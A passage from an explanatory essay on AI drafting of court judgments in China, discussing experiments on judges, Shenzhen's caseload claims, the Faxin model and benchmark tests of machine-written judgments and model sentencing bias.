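Another difficulty is that judges in Liu's experiments benefited from writing before they decided, whereas Shenzhen's judges decide first. The dissertation also reports a separate series of experiments with 184 judges. In one case, a poor man taking his pregnant wife to hospital on a motorcycle hit a pedestrian, who then spent 56 days in hospital and lost more income than the rider could easily repay. Judges who gave their verdict before their reasons were less inclined to apply the law strictly than judges who wrote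 their reasons first. So a judge who writes her own reasons after deciding may not correct herself very often, in which case she would lose less by having AI write them than Liu and Li fear. But Shenzhen's first decisions are provisional, which gives a judge more room to change her mind as she writes.

Judges can also justify a biased decision without AI. *Legal Techniques for Rationalizing Biased Judicial Decisions* (Liu and Li, 2019) reports experiments in which irrelevant facts influenced Chinese judges, who then used a range of legal techniques to justify the biased result. A judge who dislikes Tang can do the same. The model would make this quicker and would probably make the judgment read better.

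Accountability may not be much of a substitute for writing. In another of the 2016 experiments, Liu told some judges that law students at Peking University would anonymously discuss their decisions and reasons. This had no measurable effect on the judges' decisions. Anonymous discussion by students is weak pressure, as Liu suspected, but the result gives little support to the idea that judges will examine a draft closely because others will read it.

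It is also unclear whether every change of mind is an improvement. *Judicial decision making*, a Bar-Ilan University summary of research on judges, reports that judges who give written justifications tend to follow legal rules more strictly and rely less on their sense of fairness. In the motorcycle case, Liu treated strict application of the law as the more careful result, but someone who thinks the rider's poverty should reduce the damages would call a shift toward it a mistake.

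### Mixed evidence from real judges

Liu and Li ran an experiment with real judges to test the hypothesis that ready-made reasons entrench a judge's first decision. In their abstract they describe the outcome as "mixed evidence", but they do not give the number of judges, the cases, the groups, the size of any effect or the measures that supported the hypothesis. In 2026 Liu told Yicai that the hypothesis still lacked sufficient evidence and was more a worry he had as a researcher.

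A "mixed" result could mean very different things for the parties. If the drafts made judges more confident but the judges still corrected as many mistakes as before, the parties would lose little. If judges corrected fewer mistakes without becoming more confident, the parties would be harmed, and interviews probably wouldn't reveal it because the judges would feel no different.

Some accounts make the evidence sound firmer than Liu does. *Technology in the Courtroom* (2025), an article in his university's magazine, HKU Bulletin, reports that one line of his research "has found" that language models may reinforce judicial bias. In the same article, Liu says that judges can easily direct a model to write whatever they want, and that this "might" reduce self-reflection. Judge Schlegel similarly warns in *When the Tool Shapes the Thinking* that these systems often give strong support to the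 position a question implies.

### Six errors or eight

An example with invented numbers shows how an AI draft that supports a judge's first decision could leave more mistakes uncorrected. Suppose judges make 100 first decisions and 10 are wrong. Judges who write their own reasons notice and correct 4 of the mistakes, which leaves 6. Judges who revise an AI draft correct only 2, which leaves 8.

The model introduced no errors in this example. All 8 began with a judge, so a check of the drafts for false statutes or invented facts could find nothing wrong. The final error rate rises from 6% to 8%, which is a third more wrong judgments. In 10,000 cases, 200 more would be decided for the wrong party.

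The example leaves out the 90 decisions that were right at first. If writing also leads judges to change 2 of these to wrong ones, they finish with 8 wrong decisions, the same number as with the other method. An experiment that counts only corrected mistakes would therefore overstate the benefit of writing.

*Enhancing Justice* (2017), a book on reducing bias in courts, lists both less time pressure and opinion writing among the ways judges can avoid unconscious bias. AI drafting reduces time pressure, but it also means judges do less of the writing themselves. A judge who spends the saved hour rereading Tang's statement might correct 5 mistakes instead of 2, but the court will lose that benefit if it fills the hour with more cases.

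An effect of this size is also hard to detect. By a standard calculation, researchers need about 2,550 decisions in each group to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 6% error rate from an 8% one at the usual 5% significance level. If they study only first decisions that are wrong, they compare a correction rate of 40% with one of 20%, and need only about 80 such decisions in each group.

This is a good reason to use cases like Ms Long's, which lead many judges to make the same mistake. Even then, an experiment with groups as small as those in Liu's 2016 study, about 24 judges each, would miss such a difference more than half the time. A bribe mentioned in a short case summary is also easier to study than a line buried in a real file, so even a clear result would leave doubt about how often the problem arises in judges' actual work.

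### A much larger experiment in Pakistan

In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) used a much larger sample, randomly dividing 1,559 Pakistani trial judges into three groups. The first group received JudgeGPT, an assistant that uses retrieval-augmented generation with Pakistani law, and training in how to use it. The second received JudgeGPT but only a general course on technology and law. The third took the general course without receiving the assistant.

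A district with a typical share of judges in the fully trained group resolved about 1,848 more cases a year than a district with none, a rise of 6.3% over the average. Appeals fell slightly, and the quality of the writing rose slightly. The researchers built the assistant themselves, which gives them an interest in its success, but they registered their design in advance and took the case counts from court records.

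The fall in appeals is some evidence against a serious echo, because more wrong judgments ought to lead to more appeals. However, a losing party may also decide not to appeal because the reasons look convincing, in which case the echo itself would lower the appeal rate. The measure of writing quality has a related problem, because a wrong judgment can still be well written. It also relied partly on a language model, though experts had validated the model.

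Pakistan's judges also used the AI differently. They mostly asked it about legal concepts and had it help with their writing, while the core function of Shenzhen's system is to write full reasons for a decision the judge has already entered. The Pakistani experiment is therefore good evidence that judges can work faster with AI without an obvious drop in quality, but much weaker evidence about whether a full draft stops them from changing their minds. To test that, researchers would need to record each judge's first decision and check whether the judge kept it, ideally in cases where they had planted a reason to abandon it.

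### Bringing back the second look

In *AI-Judicial Simulation*, Akdemir, Lim and colleagues examine courts where models help write opinions while the judge keeps "ultimate epistemic control", and they ask which concerns better oversight could solve. The echo is hard for oversight to solve, because the judge may have full control of the text and still not know what she would have learned by writing it. Several changes to how judges work might help, but most of the evidence for them comes from other settings.

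A court could have the model draft reasons for both outcomes. Tang's judge would enter her provisional decision, then receive one draft that dismisses the claim and another that allows it. For the second draft, the model would have to find something in Tang's favor, and the missing proof about the handbook is an obvious candidate. Two equally fluent drafts might also show the judge that fluency proves very little. Liu's dissertation cites an experiment in which car experts who had to discuss opposing reasons were less likely to let a first number distort their valuations. Judges might benefit in the same way, but valuing a car is very different from deciding a dismissal, and a tired judge could easily skip the draft she disagrees with.

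Liu's one-minute pause is less of a burden, and he tested it on judges. The software could hold back the draft for a minute, or until the judge had typed two sentences on why the losing side should lose. In the experiment, though, the pause came before any decision, and each judge decided only two cases. A judge who sees the same countdown several times a day may answer messages during it instead of thinking about the case. The two-sentence requirement would be harder to ignore, and judges would again do a little of the writing themselves.

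Another approach is to change what appears on the screen. Nielsen and colleagues recommend showing several AI answers side by side, so that the judge can see where they differ, and highlighting the important passages of a document instead of replacing it with a summary. Tang's judge could then still read the line about the handbook even if the model failed to highlight it. Nielsen and colleagues also expect judges to turn to AI most in hard cases, where the model is more likely to fail and the judge is least sure of herself.

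Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues (2025) tested these screens for a different purpose in *Building a Better Lawyer*. They had 206 law students work on legal complaints with AI summaries, AI highlighting or no AI, and concluded that such help can make legal work more efficient. The students were reading one side's complaint, but a judge reviewing a draft has already taken a position, so highlighting might do less to change her mind than to speed up a student's reading.

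Training has the best evidence of changing what judges do. In Pakistan, judges who learned how to use JudgeGPT used it about four times as much as judges who took only the general course, but they shifted from generating full texts towards summarising and improving text. They also asked fewer open-ended legal questions, whose answers are harder to check. Mehmood and colleagues think these habits are more likely to leave the judge in charge. A judge who drafts her reasons before asking the model to improve them has already had a chance to discover that they don't support her decision. In Shenzhen's system, the model drafts the reasons and the judge revises them, so this kind of training would steer judges away from the function that saves them the most writing.

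## Shenzhen's caseload figures and the spread to other courts

Shenzhen's courts defend their drafting system mainly with caseload figures. Zheng reported, citing a social media post by the Shenzhen Intermediate People's Court, that each judge in the city handled an average of 744 cases in 2025, 249 more than in 2024 and 261 more than the average for Guangdong province. The court has also claimed that output jumped just after the system's launch, that drafting became much faster, and that the system has assisted with more than 600,000 cases. These figures come from the court or from state media, and outsiders cannot see the records behind them, though they can check some of the figures against each other.

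### Two averages for the same judges

If the 2025 average of 744 cases per judge was 249 more than the year before, the 2024 average was 495. But Newsgd reported in late 2024 that Shenzhen's 1,173 judges handled over 700,000 cases a year, or nearly 600 each (700,000 ÷ 1,173 ≈ 597). The two averages cannot both describe 2024 unless the court counted cases or judges differently. Output per judge rose by 50% in 2025 if the 2024 average was 495, but by 25% if it was 597.

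The court does not appear to have explained the gap. The definition of a case may have changed, because the national figures have a similar gap. Xinhua's *Chinese courts see significant progress in case backlog reduction in 2024* (2025) reported that courts received over 46 million cases in 2024. But the Supreme People's Court reported a 10.8% rise to 37.486 million for 2025, which implies only about 33.8 million the year before. The smaller count leaves out disputes that mediators settled before trial, and the larger one may include them. If Shenzhen's average shrank in the same proportion, it would fall from 597 to about 440, so this explanation fits only roughly.

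The 700,000 figure may also describe an earlier year, or the court may have divided by more judges. With 700,000 cases, an average of 495 per judge would require about 1,414 judges. The mismatch is still unexplained, and the 50% figure depends on a baseline that nobody outside the court can reconstruct.

The claim about the first months has a similar problem. From July to September 2024, Shenzhen's courts concluded 87,000 civil and commercial cases, 31% more than in the same months of 2023. China Daily's *Judiciary embraces AI for efficiency* (2025) adds that each civil and commercial judge resolved 49 cases a month, up from 33, a rise of 48.5%. Output per judge can grow faster than total output only if there are fewer judges. At 49 cases a month per judge, 87,000 cases over three months implies about 592 judges, while the 2023 figures imply about 671. Either Shenzhen had some 80 fewer civil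 judges than a year earlier or it changed whom it counted. With 671 judges in both years, the rise per judge would have been 31%.

The timing also makes it unlikely that the system produced the whole increase. It had opened only three days before the quarter began, and many judges were still learning to use it or avoiding it.

The total number of assisted cases is more plausible. At 87,000 a quarter, Shenzhen concludes about 348,000 civil and commercial cases a year. If judges used the system in 95% of them, as the court claims, the total would reach about 660,000 in two years. Yicai reported "over 600,000" in June 2026. *深圳建成全球首个AI辅助审判系统* (2026), published in September by 百姓关注, a Guizhou broadcaster's news account, gave the same number. Three more months should have added about 80,000 cases, so that figure was probably out of date. Like the 95%, the total includes cases in which the software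 did very little.

### What else could have raised output

Courts also received more cases. Nationally, they concluded 8.9% more matters in 2025 than in 2024, according to the Supreme People's Court, and nearly all of them worked without Shenzhen's system. *Supreme Court* (2026), from the news aggregator gmt8press, reports a larger rise for first-instance commercial cases, with filings up 22% and conclusions up 18.9%. If the average for Shenzhen's judges had risen by 8.9% or 18.9%, it would have gone from 495 to about 539 or 589. That would account for about 44 or 94 of the 249 extra cases.

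Some cases also take only minutes to hear. In Hangzhou's joined hearing, one judge dealt with ten bank loans in about an hour. At that rate, a Shenzhen judge could hear 25 such batches in about 25 hours and add 250 cases to the year's count, slightly more than the whole reported increase. The Shenzhen court has not published how many of its cases belonged to batches.

Mediation can raise or lower the average caseload per judge. The Shenzhen Intermediate People's Court set aside 4.73 million yuan in its 2026 budget for filing work and mediation before trial. If mediators settle simple disputes without a judge, judges have fewer but harder cases. But if a judge has to confirm each settlement, and the court counts that as a case, the average rises with very little extra work.

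Other people may have taken over some of the judges' tasks. The court has a support centre, 深圳市中级人民法院司法辅助中心, which planned in 2025 to improve the centralised delivery of court documents and to link it to centralised scheduling of hearings. A judge whose staff no longer have to track down defendants' addresses can finish more cases without any language model. Extra assistants would also help each judge finish more cases, but an average per judge doesn't include the number of assistants.

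Courts also respond to targets. Hunan's courts told the provincial legislature that all 18 of their trial-management indicators were within or better than the reasonable range in 2024, according to the provincial newspaper 湖南日报 (2025). CCTV's *China-Supreme Court/Work Report* (2025) reported that the Supreme People's Court cut back such indicators that year to reduce the burden on lower courts. But Shenzhen's own announcement ranked its judges first in the province by the number of cases they handled, so judges there have good reason to think the number matters.

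A fair comparison would need judges who did similar work without the software. Shenzhen opened the system for all civil and commercial cases on one day, so it has no civil court to serve as a control. Two other groups might serve instead: criminal judges, who got their module later, and the many judges handling small-loan cases who hardly used the system. If their output also rose by half, something other than AI caused the increase. The court could publish these groups' output from records it already has, preferably with the mix of cases, the judges' working hours and the number of assistants. Several years of figures from before June 2024 would show whether output was already rising.

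The usual comparison with the rest of the country is weaker than either of these. AsiaNews compares Shenzhen's 744 with a national average of 354, but the national figure is for 2024 and includes courts with far fewer cases. Shenzhen's average was already well above that, at 495, in a year when the system ran for only six months.

### Hours per case, and where the saved time goes

The headline of Zheng's article has judges handling cases 50% faster, while the text has them processing 50% more cases. These are different claims. A judge who works 2,000 hours a year and does nothing but decide cases has this much time for each:

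2,000 ÷ 495 ≈ 4.0 hours

2,000 ÷ 744 ≈ 2.7 hours

On these assumptions, the average case takes a third less of a judge's time. The saving would be smaller if judges also worked longer hours. At 2,500 hours, for instance, 744 cases would get 3.4 hours each. Nobody has published the hours judges worked. The figures also don't show that the parties got their judgments sooner, because a case may spend months waiting for a hearing whatever the judge does.

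The court's claim about drafting allows an estimate of how much of this the software could explain. Newsgd reported a cut from an hour to under five minutes, which saves about 55 minutes per document. If every case needs one such document, the judge can spend that time checking the draft and the file, or starting the next case.

| Use of the 55 minutes | Hours per case | Cases a year |
|---|---|---|
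| All on checking | 4.0 | 495 |
| Half on checking, half on more cases | 3.6 | 558 |
| All on more cases | 3.1 | 640 |

Even in the last row, the judge reaches only 640 cases. To reach 744, the judge would have to cut another 26 minutes from every case. That time might come from quicker reading of the file, simpler cases, help from assistants, or less checking than before. The table is only a rough guide, because cases with several documents would save more time and a case that the parties settle may need no judgment at all. But it does show that a court cannot count the same hour as both extra output and time for careful review.

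How a judge uses a saved hour depends mostly on whether another case is waiting. In a court with a backlog, a judge who finishes early gets the next file, and rereading a bank statement instead has no visible benefit unless it turns up an error. A judge is more likely to spend the time checking if the court caps the number of cases it assigns, or if a superior will probably read the case. In its November 2026 account of the consultation on new AI rules, the Supreme People's Court reported agreement that courts must put quality first and never pursue efficiency alone. That is sensible, but a judge with 744 cases needs a smaller caseload to act on it.

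### No published error rates

If judges were checking too little, more judgments should eventually be overturned on appeal or retrial. Shenzhen's court does not appear to have published its rates of appeal, reversal or retrial from before and after June 2024. Chinese courts routinely track such figures for management. Hunan's courts, for example, reported that 91.3% of civil and commercial disputes ended at first instance.

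National appeal and retrial rates cannot show what effect Shenzhen's system has had. In 2025 parties appealed 2.88% of first-instance commercial cases, down 19.5%, and sought retrial in 0.46%, down 37%, according to *2025年全国法院审结一审民商事案件653.6万件* (冯, 2026). Very few courts had Shenzhen's system that year, so something else must have caused most of the fall. If Shenzhen's appeals were to drop by a fifth from their 2024 level, that would only match the national trend.

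The reversal rate would be more informative if the court reported it by type of case. In an invented example, Shenzhen's judges decide 1,000 dismissal cases in one year and 1,500 the next, and higher courts overturn 20 and then 45, so the reversal rate rises from 2% to 3%. If the court also decides a few thousand undisputed loan cases in the second year, its overall rate may well fall even though the rate for dismissal cases has risen. Appeals also take months, so many errors from 2025 would appear only in the figures for 2026.

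### Hainan's savings and a study of 133 cases

Outside Shenzhen, the high court of Hainan, an island province in the south, has a system that extracts the key facts of a case and helps draft the judgment from earlier rulings. According to the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice, the system cut the time to produce judgments by over 50%, the time for "written judgments" by 70%, and the time for procedural documents by up to 90%.

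The order of the three figures is plausible, since a summons takes much less thought than a judgment. The difference between the first two is harder to understand. Perhaps the 50% covers the whole path from hearing to judgment and the 70% only the writing. The 70% probably doesn't cover the whole case. If drafting takes one hour out of four, cutting it by 70% saves 42 minutes, or about 18% of the judge's time. None of the figures comes with a number of cases or a method, and "up to 90%" may describe only the best type of document.

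Broader research covers much the same places. At a United Nations internet forum in Riyadh in December 2024, Ying Lin presented a paper, written with Zijing Liu and Shaoyu Liu, that analyses 133 cases in smart court systems from 2017 to 2024. According to CDSL, her research group in Brussels, the paper assesses achievements and shortcomings in jurisdictions including Shanghai, Zhejiang, Jiangsu and Shenzhen. Most of the period predates drafting with language models. The four places named are also among the richest in China, with good equipment and many software companies nearby, so a tool that works there might still fail in a poor inland county.

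### From Shenzhen to 23 courts

In a 2022 policy, the Supreme People's Court promised a working system of judicial AI by 2025. In April 2024 it began a pilot in Shanghai, Jiangsu, Zhejiang, Anhui, Shandong and Guangdong. Newsgd describes the pilot as extending a system from Zhejiang to the national level. In September 2025 the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice was still unsure whether the top court's own AI platform would reach every court.

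The top court has built the functions of Shenzhen's software into its national case-handling platform, "One Network" (一张网). In May 2026 Huang Zhijian, a vice-president of the Shenzhen court, announced that 23 intermediate and basic courts in 11 provinces were trying them out. In September 百姓关注 still gave the same number, and reported plans for a wider pilot followed by a gradual national roll-out. It called the results "very good" but gave no figures to support this.

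The 23 pilot courts are fewer than 1% of China's courts. The Supreme People's Court does not appear to have published how it chose them, which matters because courts that volunteer for a pilot tend to have keen leaders and good equipment. It is also unclear how closely they are following Shenzhen's approach. In its November account, the Supreme People's Court describes an application it developed itself, on a large language model it holds the rights to, and does not mention Shenzhen. If the pilot courts use Shenzhen's functions with a different model, the errors and time savings measured in Shenzhen may not apply to them.

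The pilot was still under way on 20 November 2026, when the court published that account. By then the court had met twice with legislators, scholars, lawyers and officials to discuss draft rules for AI-assisted adjudication. The participants agreed that courts should test the software fully, expand it step by step and never push ahead blindly to attract attention or be first. One official proposed ethical tests before a system runs, monitoring while it runs and an objective evaluation afterwards. Another participant wanted the court to consult more front-line judges, who would know best whether the 55-minute figure is accurate.

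The trial could provide the comparison that Shenzhen can't. Researchers could match each of the 23 courts with a similar court still waiting for the software, and compare their output and reversals. Better still, the top court could choose by lottery which courts get the software next. These comparisons are possible only while some courts don't have it.

### Courts with fewer cases

Liu told Yicai that spreading the system was bound to be expensive, and that some courts in central and western cities have lighter workloads and little demand for AI. Some also lack the hardware or have not finished moving from paper to electronic files. He considers it an open question whether it makes sense to devote so much computing power to them.

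The system's full cost is hard to establish. The Shenzhen Intermediate People's Court budgeted 220,200 yuan in 2026 for software development that includes its AI trial system. That can't be close to the full cost, since it comes to less than 0.4 yuan for each of 600,000 cases. The budget leaves out classified projects, and the servers may appear under another heading. Experts cited by Newsgd thought Shenzhen had enough computing power to process about 700,000 cases a year with AI but would struggle to train and adapt models for more kinds of case.

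A national platform should make the software cheaper for each court, because a county court won't have to build its own model. This partly addresses a concern, reported by AsiaNews, that the approach might succeed only in a city full of technology companies. But each court would still have to pay for scanning, training and support. If, for example, these cost 1 million yuan a year, a court with 100,000 cases would spend 10 yuan a case, while a court with 2,000 cases would spend 500 yuan a case to relieve judges who are under less pressure.

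On the other hand, judges in a quieter court have more time to use the system carefully. A judge with 250 cases a year has about eight hours for each. If no other case is waiting, she can use the time saved on drafting to check the draft, or she can work shorter hours. Judges in quieter courts could also get into the habit of signing good drafts without reading them.

Her files may be the bigger problem. If her court still keeps some evidence on paper, the model will draft only from the scanned documents. A borrower's handwritten receipt may be in her paper folder but not in the electronic file. The draft will then order him to repay money he has already paid, and it will be consistent with every document in the electronic file. A judge in Shenzhen could catch such an omission by searching the electronic file, but she would have to check the paper folder.

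## The Supreme People's Court's own model and tests of machine-written judgments

The Supreme People's Court presented its own large language model, Faxin, at a press conference on 15 November 2024. Faxin is probably the model behind the drafting software on the national platform, because the court says the software runs on a model to which the court holds the rights. No outsider appears to have published a test of Faxin's drafts, but researchers have tested other models on Chinese cases. Their results give a rough idea of what a judge should look for in a machine-written judgment.

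### What went into Faxin

The People's Court Press, the top court's publishing house, built the model on 320 million judgments, articles and other legal documents totaling 3.67 trillion characters, according to Xinhua's *China unveils AI model to facilitate judicial work* (2024). The press's editor-in-chief, Yu Maoyu, said all the material had received careful professional annotation. Annotating it by hand at one minute per document would take about 2,700 person-years, so software must have done most of it.

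Sprick's 2026 essay *AI for China's Courts* lists four sources of the model's training data. Shenzhen's court also used three of them: the public judgments website, the People's Court Case Database and the internal question-and-answer platform for court staff. The fourth is an older legal database, also called Faxin, which contains statutes, cases and academic writing. The judgments website holds almost 160 million decisions. If the developers used all of these and they averaged 3,000 characters each, the other 160 million documents would have to average about 20,000 characters to reach the total, which is the length of a long academic article. The training data may therefore include a good deal of general text, as Shenzhen's seems to.

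Yu claimed that Faxin had already improved the work of a Shenzhen court. This claim and the shared sources suggest that Faxin and Shenzhen's own system are related, but public accounts do not explain how.

Yu expected Faxin to help judges with documents, make courts apply the law more uniformly and strengthen supervision to prevent mistakes. The press also planned a search assistant for legal professionals, and one of its editors told reporters that the public could use the model for legal advice. If the same model drafts a judgment, checks it for a supervisor and then advises the losing party on whether to appeal, it could misread a statute the same way each time, and the error could go unnoticed.

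### Tests of political conformity

A laboratory at Tsinghua University and ModelBest, a company with roots at the same university, handled the model's technical development. They started from MiniCPM, a model that Sprick traces back to Alibaba's Qwen. Marketing material for Faxin promises "a correct political orientation", and the Supreme People's Court's 2022 policy requires judicial AI to follow the Socialist Core Values, the Communist Party's official list of values, from development through use.

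Such requirements are too vague for a programmer to apply, so a national standards committee turns them into specifications for training data and output. Its 2024 standard for generative AI lists violations of the core values as a main safety risk, along with discrimination, breaches of business ethics, infringement of people's rights and unreliability in specialised fields. Chinese universities have built corresponding test suites. FLAMES, from Fudan University and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, checks whether a model's answers depart from Chinese values or the law. ShieldLM, from Tsinghua, uses almost 15,000 queries, some on politics and religion.

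Political content also appears in tests of legal knowledge. LawBench, a widely used Chinese benchmark (a fixed set of test questions with a scoring method), includes questions from the state judicial examination. One asks which of four phrases does not belong to the socialist rule of law. The correct answer is "openness and fairness", and "serving the bigger picture" is one of the three that do belong.

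A Chinese developer would normally have to pass these suites, but Sprick found it unclear how the court tested Faxin itself. The suites' effect on judgments is also unknown. They probably have none in a dispute over a loan. But if a villager sues the county police for detaining her after a protest, a model that has learned to avoid anything that might "undermine social stability" could write thin reasons for her side and full ones for the police. That output would presumably pass a political conformity test.

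Sprick worries that judges will rely on AI most in politically sensitive cases, where sharing responsibility with a machine is comforting. He offers no evidence that they do. He also cites a 2023 report that 98% of Chinese courts used generative AI. Few courts had language models then, so the figure probably includes older software that fills in templates.

### How to score a machine-written judgment

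The simplest way to test a drafting model is to give it the facts of a decided case and compare its judgment with the real one. *JuDGE* (Su, Hu and colleagues, 2025) did this with 2,505 Chinese criminal judgments covering 142 charges, using 2,004 to train models and keeping 501 for testing. The model receives only the facts section, which averages about 650 characters, and has to write the whole judgment. A program then extracts the charges, sentence, fine and statutes from the model's judgment.

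Mr Zhao, the invented phone thief, can show how the scoring works. Suppose the real judgment convicted him of theft, gave him 6 months and cited four articles of the Criminal Law. The model also convicts him of theft, but gives him 12 months and cites three articles, of which two match. The sentence score divides the gap by the longer of the two sentences and subtracts the result from 1:

1 − (12 − 6) ÷ 12 = 0.50

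For statutes there are two questions. Precision is the share of the model's citations that are right, here 2 of 3, or 0.67. Recall is the share of the right articles that the model found, here 2 of 4, or 0.50. A combined score called F1 balances the two:

2 × 0.67 × 0.50 ÷ (0.67 + 0.50) ≈ 0.57

Charges are scored the same way, and Zhao's draft scores 1. Finally, two standard measures compare the wording of the reasoning section and the result with the original. METEOR looks for matching words and paraphrases, and BERTScore uses a language model to estimate how close two texts are in meaning. Both can give a bad draft a high score. A program that measures similarity rates "The defendant returned the phones" and "the defendant did not return the phones" as nearly the same sentence.

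### What retrieval adds

Su and colleagues tested small models with 3 to 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct performed best overall. They tested it as released, after training on the 2,004 judgments, and with both training and retrieval-augmented generation, which supplied two similar judgments and ten articles of law for each case.

| Score (1 is a perfect match) | As released | Trained | Trained, with retrieval |
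|---|---|---|---|
| Prison sentence | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Fine | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Charges, F1 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Statutes, recall | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Statutes, precision | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Statutes, F1 | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Reasoning section, METEOR | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| Reasoning section, BERTScore | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.85 |

Su and colleagues conclude that retrieval can effectively improve drafts, but for this model nearly all the improvement came from training, and adding retrieval did not change the combined statute score. Retrieval did raise the statute score of the smallest model, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen without chat training, from 0.67 to 0.72.

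The reason is that about two-thirds of the articles the search returned did not belong in the case. It returned ten articles, while a typical judgment in the set cites about four. Those ten included 83% of the right ones on average, but the model was not very good at ignoring the rest. With retrieval, its average draft cited roughly one article that the real judgment did not, and omitted roughly one that the real judgment cited.

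The test is easier than a judge's job because the facts come from the finished judgment, so a court has already decided whom to believe. It is also harsher, because it counts the real judgment as the only right answer, when a sentence two months longer may be just as lawful. All the cases are criminal, so the scores are weak evidence of how well a model would handle the civil disputes for which Shenzhen's court first built its system. Qwen2.5 was released in 2024 and is long out of date.

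### Following a traffic case from claim to result

*JurisBench* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) splits the work into stages developed with advice from judges in Beijing and Shandong. Its detailed test uses 1,000 civil traffic-accident cases, sorted by difficulty. At each stage the model receives the correct answers from the earlier stages, so an early mistake doesn't affect later scores. The table gives results for the 394 simplest cases.

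| Stage | Gemini 3 Pro | Qwen3-Instruct | Range of ten models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of claim | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.12–0.98 |
| Disputed issues | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.68–0.80 |
| Relevant facts | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.87–0.93 |
| Which laws apply | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.35–0.69 |
| Which articles apply | 0.54 | 0.34 | 0.05–0.54 |
| Reasons | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.91–0.93 |
| Sums owed, within 10% | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.78–0.82 |
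| Result | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.48–0.81 |
| Court of appeal | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.58–0.68 |

Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.92 for its reasons but 0.05 for choosing the articles of law. The other nine models' reasons scored about as well, whether or not the models could find the right article. The reasons score is based on similarity in meaning and a language model's rating, so it may partly reward sounding like a judge. Chen and colleagues call the overall pattern an "illusion of competence". A judge who assesses a draft by its prose would also have trouble telling these models apart.

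The row on disputed issues matters for Shenzhen, where the software lists the issues before the judge decides. Even in simple accident cases, the models' lists matched the real ones only moderately well. The last row is odd because naming the court of appeal only requires looking up the next court in the hierarchy, which a fill-in template would get right nearly every time.

Chen and colleagues then had the two strongest models, Gemini and Qwen, work through each case using their own answers from earlier stages, and stopped a case as soon as a stage scored zero. About half of Gemini's first failures came at the stage on disputed issues. Qwen most often failed first when picking out the relevant facts. Among the cases that reached the last stage, the average combined score was 7.2% for Gemini and 5.1% for Qwen.

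Those very low percentages come from multiplying the scores of all nine stages. A model that scored 0.9 at each stage would end up with 39%, and a score of 0.9 for similar wording doesn't mean that one case in ten is wrong. The contrast between the two set-ups is more useful. Giving the model corrected answers at every stage resembles having a judge check each step of a program's work, while letting it build on its own answers resembles having a judge look only at the end.

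All ten models are outdated as of October 2026. They were Gemini 3 Pro Preview, Qwen3-Instruct, Llama 3.3 70B, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o mini, Grok 4, DeepSeek-R1, Doubao-1.5-Pro, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5. GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3, both from 2024, were already old when the paper appeared, and they had the two lowest scores for choosing articles. Newer models would probably choose articles better, but these results cannot show by how much.

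### Does legal training help?

In September 2024, another group of researchers ran 13 commercial models on 215 Chinese criminal, civil and administrative cases, with reference answers from ten law graduates. The test left out complex and legally uncertain cases. GPT-4o did best, with F1 scores of 0.36 for citing the right articles, 0.59 for the decision and 0.63 for a legal opinion explaining it. The other models, all now obsolete, included GPT-3.5, Claude 3 Sonnet, Qwen2 72B, ERNIE 3.5, GLM-3 Turbo and early versions of Kimi and Doubao.

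The same researchers trained a small Baichuan model on 1,921 further cases that software had labelled. It scored 0.68 for citing articles, nearly double GPT-4o's score, and 0.81 for decisions, but only 0.47 for legal opinions. A court that trains a model on its own material may therefore get much better citations than from a general chatbot without getting better reasons. The training cases came from the same commercial database as the test cases, which may have inflated the model's scores.

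Specialised legal models do not necessarily perform well on legal tasks. ChatLaw, one such model, scored 0.16 for citing articles in that test, less than half of GPT-4o's score. In JuDGE, the legal model LexiLaw cited almost no correct statutes until Su and colleagues trained it on the drafting task. They suspect that its earlier legal training had damaged its ability to follow instructions. Faxin's 320 million documents are therefore weak evidence of how well it drafts. How its developers trained it for drafting probably matters more.

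### Changing one detail about the defendant

A draft can also be wrong because it relies on details that should not affect the sentence, and comparing it with a single real judgment will not reveal this. In *LLMs on Trial*, Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025) took 1,100 Chinese criminal judgments and changed one of these details at a time, such as the defendant's sex, the judge's age or whether the court broadcast the trial online. They varied 65 attributes with 161 possible values in total, which produced 177,100 versions. They then asked 16 models to sentence the defendants.

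Changing an irrelevant detail changed the model's answer in more than 15% of cases on average, even with randomness set to the minimum. Some of that is noise, since a model can give different answers to the same question. To find real bias, Hu and colleagues compared versions of the same case for details that consistently raised or lowered sentences. They ran 96 such comparisons for each model, and about ten would look significant by chance at the looser of their two thresholds. Of the 15 models they tested at the low-randomness setting, 14 had more significant results than chance could explain.

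Where the defendant's sex made a difference, women generally got shorter sentences. Defendants with rural household registration tended to get longer ones. Earlier studies had found both patterns among human judges, and the models probably learned them from past judgments. Consistent with this, the models that predicted real sentences more accurately were also more biased, so training a court's software on more past judgments may not fix the problem. Neither newer nor larger models were less biased, though most of the models tested were small or medium-sized, and none used retrieval.

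The models were also poor at sentencing in general. On average they were off by about 65 months, or 219% of the real sentence. A sentence that is too short can be off by at most 100%, so the large errors must have been sentences that were far too long.

A judge would notice an extra five years in a sentence, but she would be much less likely to notice an extra month that the model added because the defendant came from a village. The headline results count how many details had an effect, not how many months each added, so it is unclear how often the difference would matter to a defendant. But the judge sees only one version of the case, and however carefully she reads it, she cannot tell what the model would have written about a man from the city. If she shares the model's bias, the draft will agree with her first view, which could make her more sure of it. A court could look for this bias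 by running altered copies of real files through its software, as Hu and colleagues did.

### Adding public anger to labour disputes

In *LLM Safety in Judicial AI*, Xie, He and colleagues tested a different irrelevant influence, public opinion. They took 10,000 real judgments in labour disputes from 2019 to 2021, removed the reasons and the result, and asked five models how much the employer should pay. Then they asked again with opinion figures in the prompt, such as the share of negative comments on a topic. The figures came from about 310,000 comments on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok.

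The table converts their averages into yuan for a worker to whom the real court awarded 10,000.

| Model | Average award without opinion figures | With opinion figures |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V2.5 | 13,960 | 14,760 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15,180 | 17,840 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 18,180 | 26,490 |
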